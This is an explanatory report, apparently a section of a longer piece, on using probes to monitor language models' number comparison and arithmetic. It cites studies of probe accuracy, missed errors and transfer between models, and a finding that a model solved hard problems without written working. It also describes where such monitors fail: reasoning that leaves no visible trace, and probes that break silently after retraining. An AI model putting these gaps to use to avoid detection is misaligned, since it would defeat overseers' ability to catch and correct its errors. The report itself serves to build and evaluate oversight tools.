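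According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Comparing two numbers is much easier, so a model may well do it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

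Probes look promising for catching errors in number comparison. When one number was in scientific notation, probes identified the larger number far more reliably than the models did in their answers. An overseer could run such a probe alongside the model and check the cases where the two disagree.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested a similar idea on addition, mainly in the small model Gemma 2 2B. Their probes predicted with more than 90 percent accuracy whether the first digit of the model's answer would be right. The probes did not seem to be doing the addition themselves, because the digits of both inputs were readable by layer 5 but the first digit of the sum became readable only much later.

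They then applied a probe trained on bare sums to 685 steps in worked solutions to word problems. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were real errors, so few checks would be wasted. But the researchers say about half of the 685 steps were wrong, which suggests that the probe missed around half of the errors. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 21 of them, so a person or a calculator would still have to supply most of the right answers.

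Before relying on a probe, an overseer would have to test it on the kinds of questions it will be used for. The table shows how well probes have worked in different tests.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New examples in the training format | Comparing two numbers | 94% to 99% correct |
| A different notation | Estimating one number's size | 34% to 56% of variation explained |
| Word problems after training on bare sums | Detecting addition errors | About 85% correct |
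| Unfamiliar data sets | Detecting false claims that two probes accept | AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.82 on familiar data |

Only the first row concerns number comparison, and it is also the easiest test. The other rows suggest that a probe may work in a slightly different setting but fail in a very different one.

Probes need a separate test on close pairs because they can have a ratio effect of their own. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* used one kind of probe to estimate the size of each number and then compared the estimates. These comparisons became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of 2, and were no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15 percent. Probes trained directly to identify the larger number did better, but were also less accurate on close pairs. If the model's errors are mostly on close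 pairs, a probe could be least reliable on the pairs an overseer most needs to check.

A probe also doesn't provide an independent check. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced models' answers with probes, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13 to 9 percent because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated, at 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for answers.

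A probe can read information that the model does not use. An overseer who only wants to catch wrong answers can benefit from an accurate probe even then. But further training could remove or rearrange the unused information without changing the model's answers, and the probe could stop working without warning. An overseer who wants to claim that the model knew the right answer and gave a different one needs more evidence, such as an intervention showing that the information affects the answer. The comparison probes in the first row of the table have not had this test.

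### Moving to a new model

Two models can encode the same information along different directions in their hidden states, so an overseer would normally have to train a new probe for each model. A monitor for particular components may be even harder to transfer, since models differ in how they distribute number comparison across attention heads.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found large differences of this kind on other tasks. Disabling one attention head destroyed most of Qwen2.5-1.5B's ability to recall facts, whereas the similarly sized Pythia-1.4B lost as much only after 50 heads were disabled. Unlike Pythia, Qwen also relied on the same heads for easy and hard facts. Venkatesh suggests that a monitor based on a few components would therefore be more dependable in Qwen, and attributes the difference between the models to grouped-query attention, in which several heads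 share some of their calculations.

That explanation does not fit number comparison well. Gemma 2 9B also uses grouped-query attention, but Bhardia and colleagues found that comparison was more spread out in it than in the other five models. Qwen and Pythia also differ in their training data and in how they split text into tokens. The crucial head in Qwen2.5-1.5B was in the first layer, so disabling it might disrupt the processing of almost any text.

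Even when two models are found to share a circuit, the same monitor may not work on both. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied versions of one small transformer trained to predict steps in logical proofs. Two versions seemed to share many of their important attention heads when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads by a fixed rule, but the overlap dropped sharply when they broke ties at random. The overlap between connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

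The test questions for number comparison are the easiest thing to transfer to a new model. An overseer can give the new model the same close pairs, mixed units, misleading digits and swapped positions, and compare its errors with the old model's. Because the right answers are known, the overseer can also use the questions to check that a newly trained probe works before relying on it.
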